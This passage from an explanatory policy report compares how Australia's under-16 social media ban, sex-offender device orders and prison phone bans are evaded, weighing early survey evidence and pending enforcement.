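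Both studies rely on what young people say about themselves, and three months is early to judge a law. The eSafety survey has no comparison group of children outside Australia, so it can't separate the law's effect from ordinary changes over time. The children were also a few months older by the second survey, so if children are more likely to open accounts as they get older, the law may have had a slightly larger effect than the figures suggest. eSafety is evaluating a law that it enforces, although Stanford University researchers helped design the study and reviewed the report. Further surveys will follow the families until late 2027.

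The change in what children believe about their friends may matter more in the long run, because a child who thinks fewer classmates are on social media has less reason to join. Peter Malinauskas, the South Australian premier whose state plan led to the national law, always expected some children to get around it. He told CBS News (*Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*) that children use social media less than they would without the rule. So far the survey supports him on accounts but only slightly on use, and the children reported using social media as often as before.

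The government blames the companies. In March 2026 eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. eSafety has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps, and its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that showing some children still have accounts is not enough. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected court action against all five. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* adds that the maximum fine had doubled to A$109.2 million and that eSafety could now demand companies' documents. Australia's highest court was also hearing a challenge to the law in November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

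Parliament passed a broader law on 25 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026), social media companies will have to keep under-16s away from features such as recommendations and endless feeds. The law firm Allens thinks companies will therefore have to switch those features off for anyone who isn't logged in. If so, the new law would restrict some of the use that the account limit misses. The law takes effect 12 months after royal assent, which it hadn't received by early December, so it probably won't apply before December 2027.

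In an opinion piece cited by Khaama Press, Luria, Bhatia and boyd argue that stricter age checks could force more people to hand over identity documents and push young people towards less moderated parts of the internet.

### Devices, routes and helpers

The figures for offenders, prisoners and children measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the restrictions. Police found 40 percent of the Manchester group in breach of an order at some point over several years, while the Australian survey covered the past four weeks. The cases also differ in who controls the device, how many routes to access there are, and who helps the restricted person.

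| | Person under an SHPO | Prisoner | Australian child under 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the device | The person, with police checks on devices they know about | Whoever has hidden it, until staff find it | The child or a parent |
| How many routes exist | Any connected device the person can buy or borrow | A limited number of ways into the prison, including by air | Ten named platforms at first, plus use without an account |
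| Who helps | Often nobody, because a second phone is easy to buy | Smugglers, for money | Companies that don't check ages, and some parents |

Controlling a device helps enforcers only while they can get to it, and they can't get to a phone that an offender hasn't disclosed. Prison staff can seize any phone they see, so prisoners and smugglers concentrate on hiding phones. The Australian government doesn't control children's devices at all and has to rely on the companies that run the online services children connect to.

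The number of ways around a restriction matters less than whether anyone can close them. The ways around Australia's limit are the easiest to deal with, because a few companies run the platforms that most children use, and a regulator can sue a company much more easily than it can supervise every teenager. But those companies lose users when they enforce the limit. Police supervising an offender can't ask every shop and café to refuse him a phone or an internet connection, so they depend heavily on what he tells them.

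Helpers can defeat a restriction that would otherwise be strong. A prisoner acting alone would struggle to get a phone past a wall, a scanner and a search, but a gang with a drone can deliver one over the wall. Many platforms have let children stay, and eSafety suggests that this is why few have used a VPN or a parent's help. If companies start checking ages properly, more children may use these methods, so the low use in 2026 is weak evidence of how well a stricter limit would hold.
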